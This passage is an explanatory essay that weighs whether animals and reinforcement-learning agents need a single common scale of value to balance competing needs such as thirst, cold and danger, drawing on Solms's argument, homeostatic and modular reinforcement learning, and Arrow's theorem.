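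Flexibility might be a better sign of a common currency than trade-offs are. Evolution could have given worms a circuit for weighing food against dryness, a conflict they have faced for millions of years, but it could not have shaped one for weighing video games against cold. An animal with eight needs and a separate circuit for each pair would have 28 circuits. If it converted every need into one currency, it would have only eight conversions and could add a new motive without comparing it with each of the others. Testing an animal with motives its ancestors never had to compare would show whether it has a general scale, but not whether it feels that scale.

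### Whether the brain has one scale of value

Neuroscientists have looked for a general scale of this kind in the human brain. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in 2012 that there is one, based on studies that recorded people's brain activity as they chose between rewards. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with the value a person placed on an option, whether it was food, money or something else. In their view, the brain converts different rewards into one kind of signal to compare them.

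Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against the idea of a common currency in 2021. Researchers calculate a reward's value from a person's choices and then look for brain activity that varies with it. But that activity might reflect something else that varies with value, since people also pay more attention to a large reward and respond to it more vigorously. Hayden and Niv also point out that a brain does not need values in order to choose, because it can learn directly which action to take in which situation. A deer might learn to run when it smells a wolf without assigning a value to running or drinking.

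In 2023, by contrast, Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown denied that there is a universal scale of value. They think people can compare options only with reference to a particular consideration, such as a current goal, an idea that comes from Chang's covering considerations. Someone may rank two meals by taste today and by cost tomorrow, without a scale that combines taste and cost. Walasek and Brown expect people to make many choices by ranking options or using simple rules of thumb, rather than by adding up amounts.

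Choosing by rankings has a drawback. Suppose the deer can spend the night in a meadow, in a wood or on a ridge, and ranks them as follows.

| Need | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Meadow | Wood | Ridge |
| Cold | Wood | Ridge | Meadow |
| Danger | Ridge | Meadow | Wood |

If the deer chooses the place that most of its needs favour, it prefers the meadow to the wood, because thirst and danger both favour the meadow. It prefers the wood to the ridge because of thirst and cold, but it also prefers the ridge to the meadow because of cold and danger. It could keep moving among the three all night, because wherever it is, most of its needs favour one of the other places.

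The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule cannot remove this kind of difficulty. With three or more options, and under a few mild conditions, any method that always turns several rankings into one consistent ranking must let one of them decide everything. For an animal, that would mean giving one need strict priority, which has the drawbacks already described for the deer that always puts air first. The deer can avoid this by using more than rankings. If it can tell that the danger in the wood matters far more than the cold on the ridge, it can compare amounts across needs, which means it has a common currency.

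This is a better argument for a common currency than the existence of trade-offs, but it applies only to an animal that has to be consistent. Walasek and Brown accept inconsistency as a consequence of having no universal scale, and connect it with the inconsistencies that psychologists find in human choices. A real deer also doesn't have to compare all three places again at every step. The hungry and thirsty mice mostly repeated their last choice, and a similar habit would keep the deer in one place long enough to rest.

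Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain puts motives on one scale by default whenever it chooses, though they do not claim that people are unable to do so. Cabanac's volunteers gave numbers for the cold and the game because he asked for them, and those numbers predicted their behaviour well. His experiments do not show whether the volunteers compared the same amounts when nobody was asking.

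## Whether a single reward signal can balance several needs

Nobody has settled whether brains use a single scale of value, but engineers can build an agent that uses one and test how well it balances several needs. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes an action at each step, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It learns to act in ways that increase its total reward. The reward is a scalar, a single number however many needs the agent has. If needs could not be compared on a common scale, an agent that learned from one number should be unable to keep several of them in balance.

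Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, argues that aspects of intelligence such as perception, memory, planning and social skills can all arise in an agent that only tries to maximize its reward, provided its world is rich enough. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the place.

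The example includes only one need, but a real squirrel also has to stay warm and avoid hawks. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but they don't work out the squirrel's weights. Their evidence from board games is more helpful. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still learned to balance things that Go players treat as distinct, such as influence and territory.

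Chess is closer to Solms's problem, because no number of extra pieces makes up for a checkmated king. A program that simply added up the value of its pieces would sometimes capture a queen even when doing so lost the game. AlphaZero's reward depends only on the result of the game, so a single number was enough to train it to protect something irreplaceable. But AlphaZero could learn from any number of lost games, whereas an animal whose only reward was survival would die the first time it failed.

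Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that agents with several objectives should learn from a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. Some of their objections apply only to certain scalar rewards. They point out that a weighted sum cannot reach every good compromise, which is why no fixed weights would always send the woman in the burning building to the landing. A curved score would, and it is still scalar. They also argue that one signal cannot combine hunger with pain, since pain calls for an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But an agent that maximizes its total reward over time can account for this difference. If it would lose 50 points within a minute from a wound and 50 over the next day from hunger, it can treat the wound, then eat, and avoid most of both losses.

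The objection about changing goals is harder to answer. Suppose a deer learns that a trip to the stream is worth 3 points for the water and −1 for the cold. If it remembers only the total of 2, and winter then makes cold count three times as much, it has to make the trip again to learn that the total is now 0. A deer that remembered the 3 and the −1 separately could work this out without going. This is useful because an animal's priorities change several times a day, but it only requires the deer to keep separate records. The deer can still choose by the total.

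### The conditions for a scalar reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies which goals a scalar reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of the agent's observations and actions. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. The paper proves that a scalar reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions.

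- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, some biased coin makes it indifferent between a certain banana and a toss for an apple or chocolate.
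- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

When all five hold, the value u of a history has a simple form:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is the next event, h is everything that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the event, and γ(t) is the discount, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

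An animal that needs one meal and one drink breaks the condition about time, under which an earlier event can weaken or erase a preference but never reverse it. After a meal the animal prefers a drink to a second meal, but after a drink its preference reverses, so no fixed rewards for eating and drinking can express this goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that rewards which depend only on the latest step cannot express some goals. Counting the animal's hunger and thirst as part of each step solves the problem, because a drink can then earn more when the animal is thirsty. The reward is still one number, but calculating it requires measuring both needs.

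Solms doesn't have to reject completeness, because it requires a ranking, which he needs too, but not a unit of measurement. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) say in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that because of completeness, a reward function can only encode goals that exclude both incomparable and incommensurable values. On Chang's distinction, completeness excludes only incomparable values, which can't be ranked, and not incommensurable ones, which lack a common unit.

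The theorem derives a common unit from choices between risks, rather than assuming one. Suppose a deer is indifferent between a thirsty night in the thicket and a gamble with a 95% chance of drinking safely and a 5% chance of meeting the wolf. If drinking safely is worth 1 and meeting the wolf is worth 0, the thirsty night is worth 0.95. The deer's choices put thirst and danger on one scale, even though it never measured one against the other.

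### Never risking suffocation for food

This construction works only if the deer has a break-even point, which the continuity condition guarantees. An animal with an absolute priority has no such point. For example, a seal that hunts under the ice and breathes at a hole can stay on the ice and go hungry, or dive and either eat or drown. It prefers eating to hunger and hunger to drowning, so under the continuity condition there must be some risk of drowning at which it is indifferent between diving and staying.

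A seal that would never risk drowning for food stays on the ice however small the risk, but prefers to dive if there is none. No level of risk makes it indifferent between diving and staying, so no scalar reward can represent its preferences. A large penalty for drowning only approximates them. If staying hungry is worth 0, a meal 1 and drowning −1,000,000, the seal dives whenever the risk is below one in 1,000,001. A bigger penalty lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero.

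Debreu's proof about strict priority relied on air levels varying continuously. Here there are only three outcomes, which can be scored 3, 2 and 1, and the difficulty comes from their probabilities. It can be avoided in the same way, however. If the seal cannot tell a risk smaller than one in a billion from no risk, a penalty worth a billion meals makes it behave exactly as if air had absolute priority.

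Real seals dive even though every dive carries some risk. A seal that put air absolutely first would stay on the ice and starve. Continuity therefore excludes a priority that no animal could survive with, at least when leaving either need unmet can kill it.

### Methods that keep the needs apart

When engineers want a limit that an agent cannot trade away, they can keep it separate from the main reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, for example, the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit. This formalizes the "hard viability constraints" that Solms and colleagues say a weighted sum obscures.

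Suppose the seal's drowning risk must average no more than 1 in 10,000 per dive. A long dive brings 3 fish at a risk of 2 in 10,000, and a short dive brings 1 fish at no risk. Making only long dives would exceed the limit. If the seal alternates between the two, it averages 2 fish per dive at exactly the permitted risk, which is the most it can catch within the limit.

No fixed penalty for risk teaches the seal to alternate between the dives. If each 1 in 10,000 of risk subtracts λ fish from the reward, the long dive is worth 3 − 2λ and the short one is worth 1. The seal always takes the long dive when λ is below 1 and the short one when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the dives are worth the same, so the seal has no reason to prefer any particular mixture. Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning researcher, showed in 2020 that in general one cannot turn a constrained problem into an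 ordinary one by combining its rewards. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of their conditions, and the seal's preferences violate independence. It prefers the short dive to the long one, but it prefers a coin toss between the long dive and staying home to a toss between the short dive and staying home, because the toss halves the risk.

A common training method adjusts the weight on risk, λ, as the agent learns. λ rises whenever the average risk is over the limit and falls whenever it is under, so it ends up hovering around 1. This is one way an agent could set its weights without somebody working them out in advance for every situation. The agent has to keep separate tallies of fish and risk, but the adjustment is simple arithmetic. The method protects the seal only on average, since the seal still takes the riskier dive half the time.

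Lexicographic methods put the needs in a strict order. The agent learns a separate estimate of how well each action meets each need. It keeps only the actions that are best, or close enough to best, for the most important need, then uses the next need to choose among them. Suppose the deer puts safety first and estimates that it has a 99% chance of avoiding the wolf in the thicket, 98% at the sheltered spring and 90% at the stream. With no tolerance, it picks the thicket and gets no water. If it accepts anything within 2 percentage points of the best, it keeps both the thicket and the spring as options and chooses the spring because it has water.

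The result in this example depends on the tolerance, which is fixed. If the spring is dry and the deer is about to die of thirst, it should accept the 90% at the stream, but with a tolerance of 2 points it never will. The tolerance would have to grow with the deer's thirst, and the deer would then be weighing thirst against danger. A strict order is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants a machine never to do something than to an animal.

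### Reward as a fall in drive

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, two neuroscientists, defined a scalar reward for exactly the kind of creature that Solms describes. In their theory, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out, the state of the body is a point in a space with one dimension for each need. The drive D measures how far that point is from the preferred levels:

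D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where each d is a deficit, and n and m set the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers D.

In the burning building, the woman starts with 6 for overheating and 9 for suffocation. With n = 4 and m = 2, her drive is the square root of 6⁴ + 9⁴, or about 88.6. Going to the cellar leaves her at (1, 9) and lowers the drive to 81.0, for a reward of about 7.6. Going to the landing leaves her at (6, 6) and lowers it to 50.9, for a reward of about 37.7. An agent that maximizes this reward goes to the landing. The table compares other settings and adds the case in which the air is clean.

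| Setting | Cooling from 6 to 1 in clean air | The same cooling with suffocation at 9 (cellar) | Suffocation from 9 to 6 with overheating at 6 (landing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, m = 1 (plain sum) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| n = 2, m = 1 (sum of squares) | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| n = 4, m = 2 | 35 | 7.6 | 37.7 |

With the first two settings, the reward for cooling down is the same however badly the woman needs air. With the third, severe suffocation cuts that reward by almost four-fifths. With these settings, an urgent need reduces the reward for meeting the others, much as hunger dulled the mice's response to a sore paw, although no step in the formula gives one need control. Keramati and Gutkin chose n greater than m and m greater than 1 partly to get this effect, citing evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The same choice also makes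 food more rewarding to a hungrier animal and a steady supply more rewarding than a gamble with the same average.

Setting n = 4 also works better than squaring when there are many needs. One fatal deficit of 10 gives a drive of 100, while seven tolerable deficits of 4 give a drive of about 42. It would take 40 deficits of 4 to outweigh the fatal one. The formula still doesn't treat death specially, so it penalizes fatal states heavily but doesn't rule them out.

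If reward is the fall in an animal's drive, then without discounting the total reward depends only on where the drive starts and ends. Suppose the drive is 10, and the animal can either reduce it straight to 0 or let it climb to 50 first. The direct route earns 10. The detour loses 40 and then gains 50, so it also earns 10, even though the animal may nearly have died on the way. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much with each step of delay, the direct route still earns 10 but the detour earns −40 + 45 = 5. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also minimizes the discounted total of the drive. They offer this as a reason why animals prefer rewards sooner.

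The reward in this theory is very close to what Solms and Friston call valence. Both depend on movement towards or away from the preferred level, so both combine several needs into a single signal of better or worse. Solms thinks an animal feels valence, whereas Keramati and Gutkin define reward without mentioning feeling.

In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that brought water to the mouth, but not one that sent water straight to the stomach. The stomach water relieved their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the reward from the taste and feel of water in the mouth, which predict how far the drive will fall. This would also explain why saccharine is rewarding although it contains no energy. Solms's view that the animals were seeking a pleasant sensation predicts the same pecking. *Homeostatic Reinforcement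 Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the dopamine response to the taste of salt depends on whether the animal is short of it.

Active inference and reward-based theories are similar on this point, though Solms might prefer active inference. Keramati and Gutkin show that the drive can be read as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in its present state. Active inference penalizes improbable states in the same way. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say that active inference tries to do without reward, but the agents in their paper still give each course of action a single total.

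### One number and two gauges

An agent that learns from a single reward number can also have other information to act on. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated four-legged animals with eight motorized joints to feed themselves on red and blue balls, which supplied two nutrients. The level of each nutrient fell steadily, and an animal died if either level went too far above or below its target.

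At every step, the neural network that controlled the animal received 69 numbers. Of these, 27 described the animal's posture and movement, 40 described the distance and direction of the balls, and two gave the levels of the nutrients. The network learned from a single reward, which was 100 times the fall in the sum of the squared deviations, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort.

The network receives a separate reading for each need, so it can learn how the reward for each ball depends on which need is low. Suppose red is 0.5 below its target and blue is on target, so the sum of squares is 0.25. A red ball raises red by 0.1 and lowers the sum to 0.16, for a reward of 9 points. A blue ball pushes blue 0.1 above its target and raises the sum to 0.26, for a penalty of 1 point. If blue is low instead, the rewards are reversed. The network therefore learns to seek whichever colour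 the animal lacks. An agent that received only the total could not learn this, because the total is 0.25 in both cases.

The trained animals chose the food that made up their shortage. In a second version, the body converted a surplus of one nutrient into the other, and the animals sought both foods only when they were short of both. In a third, one nutrient stopped mattering. The reward formula was the same each time, but the animals learned three ways of handling an unbalanced diet, all of which biologists have seen in locusts. Yoshida and colleagues also changed the weights in the formula. When blue counted up to 16 times as much as red, the animals let their red levels drift further from the target. So the designer of a scalar reward still has to choose sensible weights, even when the formula squares the deficits.

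After training, the researchers fixed the networks and changed the food so that every ball contained the same mixture, whatever its colour. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, agents that were short of blue appeared to keep collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, and took in far too much red. They might have stopped if they had noticed their red level rising with every blue ball. A scalar reward doesn't prevent an agent from learning this, but these agents could no longer learn because their networks were fixed.

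### A test from Solms's own group

Some of Solms's collaborators recently tested whether concentrating on one need at a time helps an agent survive (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026, *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*). They say reinforcement learning could also handle the problem, using readings from the body and a homeostatic reward, but they chose active inference because precision is already a basic quantity in it. They placed their agent on a grid of 36 squares, two with food and two with water. Its stores of food and water each held five units and fell by one at every step, and it died if either ran out. A third need, which they call suffocation, got worse on the water squares and recovered elsewhere, but could not kill the agent.

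The agents' readings of their own bodies were unreliable. One agent spread its attention evenly and read each store correctly 65% of the time. Another had the same total precision but concentrated it on whichever need it believed was greatest, and read that one correctly 90% of the time and the others about 57%. Over 11 layouts, the agent that concentrated survived 41% of its 60-step trials, and the one that spread its attention survived 20%. A third agent, which concentrated on its smallest need, did worse than either. Even an agent that knew the rules of the grid in advance survived only about 66% of its trials.

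These results are good evidence that prioritizing helps when an agent cannot sense everything clearly at once, and they support Solms's idea that a need in control gets extra precision. They are also consistent with a single final score, because all these agents chose their actions by expected free energy and differed only in what they sensed well. In the easiest layouts, an agent that always attended to hunger did just as well as one that switched between needs. When food and water alternated as the more urgent need, the agent that switched survived about 23 percentage points more often.

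The way the agent ranks its needs is hard to reconcile with the claim that they have no common denominator. It measures each need as the fraction of the store that is gone, from 0 (full) to 1 (empty), and attends to the largest. An 80% shortage of food therefore counts the same as an 80% shortage of water, which is reasonable in a world where both stores run down at the same speed and kill at the same point. But suffocation is measured on the same scale, so the agent will attend to suffocation at 80%, which cannot kill it, before thirst at 60%, which soon will.

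### What happens to the six steps

The simulated animals learned from a single sum of squares and kept both nutrients near their targets, which refutes the strong form of step 2, that needs cannot be put on any common scale. The weaker version in the 2026 paper, that a simple weighted sum is not enough, still holds. The comparison strengthens step 3, that an organism must register each need separately, because calculating a homeostatic reward requires a separate reading of each need, and the agent needs those readings again to choose its food. But in the simulated animals the categories of need are just two of the network's 69 inputs, kept apart by having a separate line for each.

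Step 4 becomes less compelling. The animals could head for only one ball at a time, so they faced Solms's bottleneck. Their networks worked out each movement from all the inputs together, and the training didn't require one need to take over. The animals may have behaved as though one did, since they went for the nutrient they lacked, but that behavior was a result of learning.

Scalar reward deals with part of step 5, because the value of cooling down changes automatically when the air gets worse. It handles new situations less well. Training each simulated animal took up to 150 million decisions, which at 20 a second is nearly three months of continuous activity, and the animals could die and start again. Someone in a burning building has only a few minutes and can't start again. The reward could still help there, because an agent could turn back whenever its drive rose. But the agent would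 have to learn from the reward quickly, and giving it several reward signals would not by itself make it learn fast enough.

As for step 6, the reward was not among the 69 inputs. It was used only to change the network during training, and the animals kept feeding themselves without it afterward. If the fall in drive is such an agent's counterpart of valence, these animals balanced their two needs without that signal. Solms could reply that he would expect this of a habit, which in his view an animal no longer has to feel, and he could point to the blue balls to show how badly a habit copes when the world changes.

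## Whether separate needs can be ranked by a learned arbiter

The simulated animals that fed on red and blue balls learned from one reward, so their designers had combined the two nutrients before learning began. Modular reinforcement learning can instead give each need its own reward and its own learner. The learners often favour different actions, but the agent has only one body, so it also requires an arbiter, a rule that turns the learners' preferences into a single action. This is closer to Solms's picture, because the needs stay separate until the agent has to act.

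### One learner for each need

Each learner keeps a score, called a Q-value, for every action the agent could take. The score estimates how much of the learner's own reward will follow from that action. After every step, each learner receives its own reward and corrects its score for the action the agent took, even if the learner had favoured a different one.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an arbiter that adds the learners' scores for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose the deer's thirst is 8 and its cold is 6, and each learner scores a place by how much going there would lower the need it handles.

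| Action | Thirst learner | Cold learner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream in the open | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Thicket | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered spring | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The deer goes to the spring because it has the highest total score, although neither learner ranks it first. If the arbiter instead gave control to the learner with the highest single score, the deer would go to the stream.

In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) chose the winner differently, with a method he called W-learning. Each learner keeps track of how much it loses when the agent follows another learner, and the one whose loss would be largest takes control. If the deer goes to the thicket, the thirst learner loses 8, and if it goes to the stream, the cold learner loses 6, so thirst wins. But suppose the thicket has a puddle that would lower thirst by 7. The thirst learner would then lose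 only 1 there, so the deer goes to the thicket although thirst is still its larger need. Solms says that priorities depend on opportunities as well as needs, and comparing losses produces that dependence. But the method assumes that a loss of 1 in thirst is as bad as a loss of 1 in cold.

An arbiter also affects what the learners learn. Q-learning, a common method, scores an action as though the best actions for that learner's own reward will follow it, which is a mistake if the arbiter may choose something else. Suppose the deer is one step from a stream on its left and one step from a thicket on its right, and must spend the night wherever it goes. The thirst learner gives 10 points to stepping left and 0 to stepping right, and the cold learner does the reverse. Both give 9 to standing still, because each score is calculated as if that learner's preferred step comes next, when the reward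 will be worth slightly less. An arbiter that adds the scores gets 18 for standing still and 10 for either step, so the deer stands still all night.

Another method, Sarsa, scores an action by what the agent goes on to do. A deer that keeps standing still reaches neither place, so both scores for standing still fall towards 0 and the deer eventually sets off. Russell and Zimdars found that if every learner uses Sarsa, the agent arrives at the best behaviour for the sum of all the rewards, which separate Q-learners may not do. The agent then learns through separate learners but still ends up pursuing a single total.

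### One learner against four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether an agent manages its needs better with several learners than with one. The agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around its own point, with neighbouring points about ten squares apart. It could see the nine squares around it and read its four internal levels, one for each resource. Every level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step. Staying at the richest spot for one resource would raise that level while the other three ran down. The agent could not die, but it had only one run of 30,000 steps and had to learn while its levels were falling.

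One version had a single learner, whose reward was the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's drive. The other had four smaller learners with the same total number of adjustable parameters. Each of the four received the same information as the single learner, but its reward depended only on its own level. The arbiter added their scores.

The agent with four learners brought its levels to the target sooner than the single learner, which at first overshot. The four-learner agent also needed far less random exploration. Engineers usually make a new agent act at random for a while to explore its world, and the single learner did better the longer this period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The four learners did as well or better with almost no random period, taking a random action only 1% of the time. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the needs made the agent explore. When the food learner's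 scores led the agent to food, the water learner was "dragged along" and learned about a place it would not have chosen.

Solms thinks that an animal in an unfamiliar place has to feel its way by trial and error. In Dulberg and colleagues' study, conflict between the agent's needs produced the trials, and the agent learned from them without anything the researchers describe as feeling. But its situation was forgiving, because it had thousands of steps to make harmless mistakes.

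Halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth level at 20, a value the agent had never encountered. The four learners kept the other three levels near their targets, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Part of this difference may come from the reward rather than from the number of learners. With the fourth level stuck 15 above its target, the single learner's drive is √(15⁴), or 225, even when the other three needs are perfectly satisfied. Bringing one of those needs from a deficit of 1 to 0 would normally lower the drive by 1, but now lowers it by about 0.002, so the single learner has almost no incentive to meet the needs it can still affect. The same feature of the formula was useful in the earlier burning-building example, where severe suffocation reduced the reward for cooling down, but it is harmful when the agent can never meet its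 most urgent need.

The four learners avoided this problem because each one's reward was the fall in its own squared deviation, whatever the other levels were. Because their scores are added, the agent roughly tries to reduce the sum of the squares, which is also a single number. A fairer comparison would have given the single learner a reward based on that sum too, to separate the effect of having four learners from the effect of the formula.

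The later journal version of the work, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), proposes that the same principles may explain why writers have long described people as consisting of "multiple selves". The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the learners as competing when the agent selects an action. But the arbiter adds their scores, so no learner has to win, and the agent can go somewhere that is only second best for each of them.

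This arbiter works because Dulberg and colleagues gave all four needs the same starting level, target, rate of decline and reward formula. A score of 3 from the water learner therefore means the same as a score of 3 from the food learner. In Solms's examples, nobody has put the needs on a common scale in this way.

### When the scores share no scale

Suppose a rabbit can go towards some food, which takes it near a wolf, or go the other way. A food learner scores the two directions 0.8 and 0.7, and a wolf learner scores them −0.5 and 0.1. The scores add up to 0.3 and 0.8, so the rabbit turns away. Now suppose the food learner's rewards were all 10 times larger. On its own, this learner would behave as before, because all its scores would grow in proportion. But the totals would be 7.5 and 7.1, and the rabbit would walk towards the wolf.

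Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, connected this problem to Arrow's theorem, the result about voting that also bears on whether a deer can choose a resting place from its rankings alone. They treated the learners as voters and the agent's action as the outcome of the election. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, restate the conditions that an ideal arbiter should meet:

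- Universality: the arbiter can handle any set of learners.
- Unanimity: if every learner prefers an action, the arbiter selects it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whether another action is available makes no difference to how the arbiter treats two given actions.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one learner's scores by the same amount does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no learner gets its way every time.

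When there are three or more actions, no arbiter can meet all five conditions. Scale invariance is the main obstacle. An arbiter that must ignore the size of each learner's scores cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, so it must rely mostly on rankings, which can form a cycle when combined.

This result is the best formal support for Solms's premise. If thirst, cold and danger have no common measure, every general rule for combining them has serious faults. But an animal does choose among its needs, usually well enough to survive, so its brain must violate at least one of the conditions. Scale invariance is the obvious one to drop, because once an exchange rate between the scores is fixed, adding them up satisfies the other four.

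An arbiter does not need an exchange rate between needs if zero means the same thing for every need. Suppose each need's score is the margin that an action would leave before death, and the arbiter multiplies the margins together. In the burning building, where a deficit of 10 is fatal, the cellar leaves the woman with deficits of 1 and 9, so the margins are 9 and 1 and their product is 9. The landing leaves her with deficits of 6 and 6, so the margins are 4 and 4 and their product is 16, and she goes to the landing. If the margin for air is measured in seconds, at 30 seconds a unit, the products become 270 and 480 and the landing still wins. An action that leaves any need at a fatal deficit scores 0, however well it meets the others. The mathematician John Nash used a similar product in 1950 to settle bargains between people whose gains have no common unit.

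The product rule doesn't refute the theorem. It cannot handle negative scores, and it depends on where zero falls on each scale. If zero were as arbitrary as it is on the Celsius scale, somebody could add 10 to every air margin. The cellar would then score 99 and the landing 56, and the woman would go to the cellar. The rule also fixes the trade-off between needs, since halving one margin always cancels out doubling another, and that trade-off will be wrong for some pairs of needs. But it does show that needs can be weighed against each other without a common unit of measurement, using only the fact that running out of any one of them is fatal, which Solms already assumes.

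### An arbiter with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues suggested a "benevolent dictator", a separate module that chooses which learner controls the agent. Simpkins and Isbell built one that learns, called Arbi-Q. Like the other learners, it keeps scores and corrects them after each step, but it scores learners instead of actions. It learns, for example, that the agent does well by following the wolf learner when the wolf is close and the food learner when the wolf is far away. Multiplying a learner's scores by ten does not affect Arbi-Q's choices, because Arbi-Q uses only the chosen learner's highest-scoring action, not the scores themselves.

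Simpkins and Isbell tested Arbi-Q on a simulated rabbit in a grid of 25 squares. The food learner received 1 point for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one. The wolf learner received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without meeting it. When the researchers multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by ten, so that the two learners' scales no longer matched, a rabbit that added up the scores settled at a lower level of performance than before, while a rabbit with Arbi-Q did as well as before.

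This matters to engineers because they want to combine modules written by different people. Gupta, Anand and colleagues, in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same difficulty: the modules often have conflicting goals and incomparable reward scales. Modules also make each learning problem smaller. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can occupy 25³, or 15,625, combinations of squares, but the food learner has to consider only the 625 combinations for rabbit and food. Arbi-Q loses some of this advantage if it has to consider all 15,625 combinations itself, though for each one it scores only two learners instead of four directions.

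Arbi-Q also misses compromises that adding scores can find. It could send the deer to the stream by following the thirst learner or to the thicket by following the cold learner, but never to the sheltered spring, which neither learner ranks first. Solms's account, in which one need takes priority, can have the same limitation.

Arbi-Q still needs a reward of its own, which a designer must write. In the rabbit's world it was 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Compared with an ordinary step, a meal gains half a point and meeting the wolf loses half a point, so one meal exactly makes up for being eaten, after which the rabbit reappears somewhere else. A designer who thought being eaten was worse would choose different numbers. The learners' scores don't need a common scale because the arbiter's own reward supplies one.

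Natural selection could do for an animal what the designer does for the simulated rabbit, but learning would be harder for the animal. The simulated rabbit could learn about wolves by being eaten many times, whereas a real arbiter would need a reward that arrived before death and reflected how well the animal was doing overall. Solms could say that valence is this reward, because it registers whether things are getting better or worse for the organism, whichever need is responsible. The reward would then be one number shared by all the needs, and it would train the arbiter whether or not the animal felt it.

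### Feelings would have to be comparable too

The theorem is also a problem for Solms's argument if animals use feelings to rank their needs. If the deer's feelings of thirst, cold and fear differ only in quality, the deer can tell them apart, but like an arbiter with three scores on unrelated scales, it doesn't know which should come first.

Feeling helps if the deer can also tell that its fear is worse than its thirst. The deer then ranks its needs by how strong or unpleasant the feelings are, which is a common scale of the sort Cabanac described. The qualities of the feelings would still be useful afterwards, since thirst directs the deer to water and fear directs it away from the wolf. But in step 6 of his argument, Solms treats these qualities as the solution to the ranking problem, and they don't solve it on their own.

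People compare the strength of different feelings, as Cabanac's volunteers did with the cold and the video game. But this doesn't explain how a deer's fear becomes stronger than its thirst when a wolf is near. If some process in the brain sets the intensity of each feeling according to the danger and the state of the body, that process has already ranked the needs, and the deer's comparison of its feelings only passes on that ranking.

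Feelings could help set priorities without being comparable. An arbiter like Arbi-Q could learn from experience to attend to fear near wolves and thirst near water, without comparing their strength. It would only need to tell the feelings apart, and signals on numbered wires would work just as well.

### The ranking rule in the Cape Town agents

Solms's collaborators in Cape Town have built agents with several needs, and these agents also need an arbiter. In August 2026, Grimbly and colleagues tested the forager that concentrates its precision on its most urgent need, which it identifies with a simple formula, the fraction of each store that is gone. It survived about twice as many trials as an agent that spread its precision evenly, while an agent that favoured its least urgent need did worse than either. That last agent divided the same budget just as unevenly, so the advantage came from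 attending to the right need.

The doubling depends on the layouts. No agent survived when food or water was six squares away, and the agent with even precision never survived at medium distances. On the five easiest layouts that counted towards the result, the agent that moved its precision survived about 70% of its trials, 29 percentage points more than the agent with even precision. The advantage also shrank when food was more likely to turn to poison as the agent stepped on it. At the lowest rate of poisoning, the agent that moved its precision survived 56% of its trials and the other survived 22%. At the highest rate, they survived 8% and 4%.

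Shifting precision changed both how well the agent sensed its body and how it judged its plans. To separate these effects, Grimbly and colleagues built a variant that sensed the urgent need more sharply but planned as if all its readings were equally reliable. Its survival was 20 percentage points lower than the full agent's. This fits Solms's account, in which precision affects action as well as perception.

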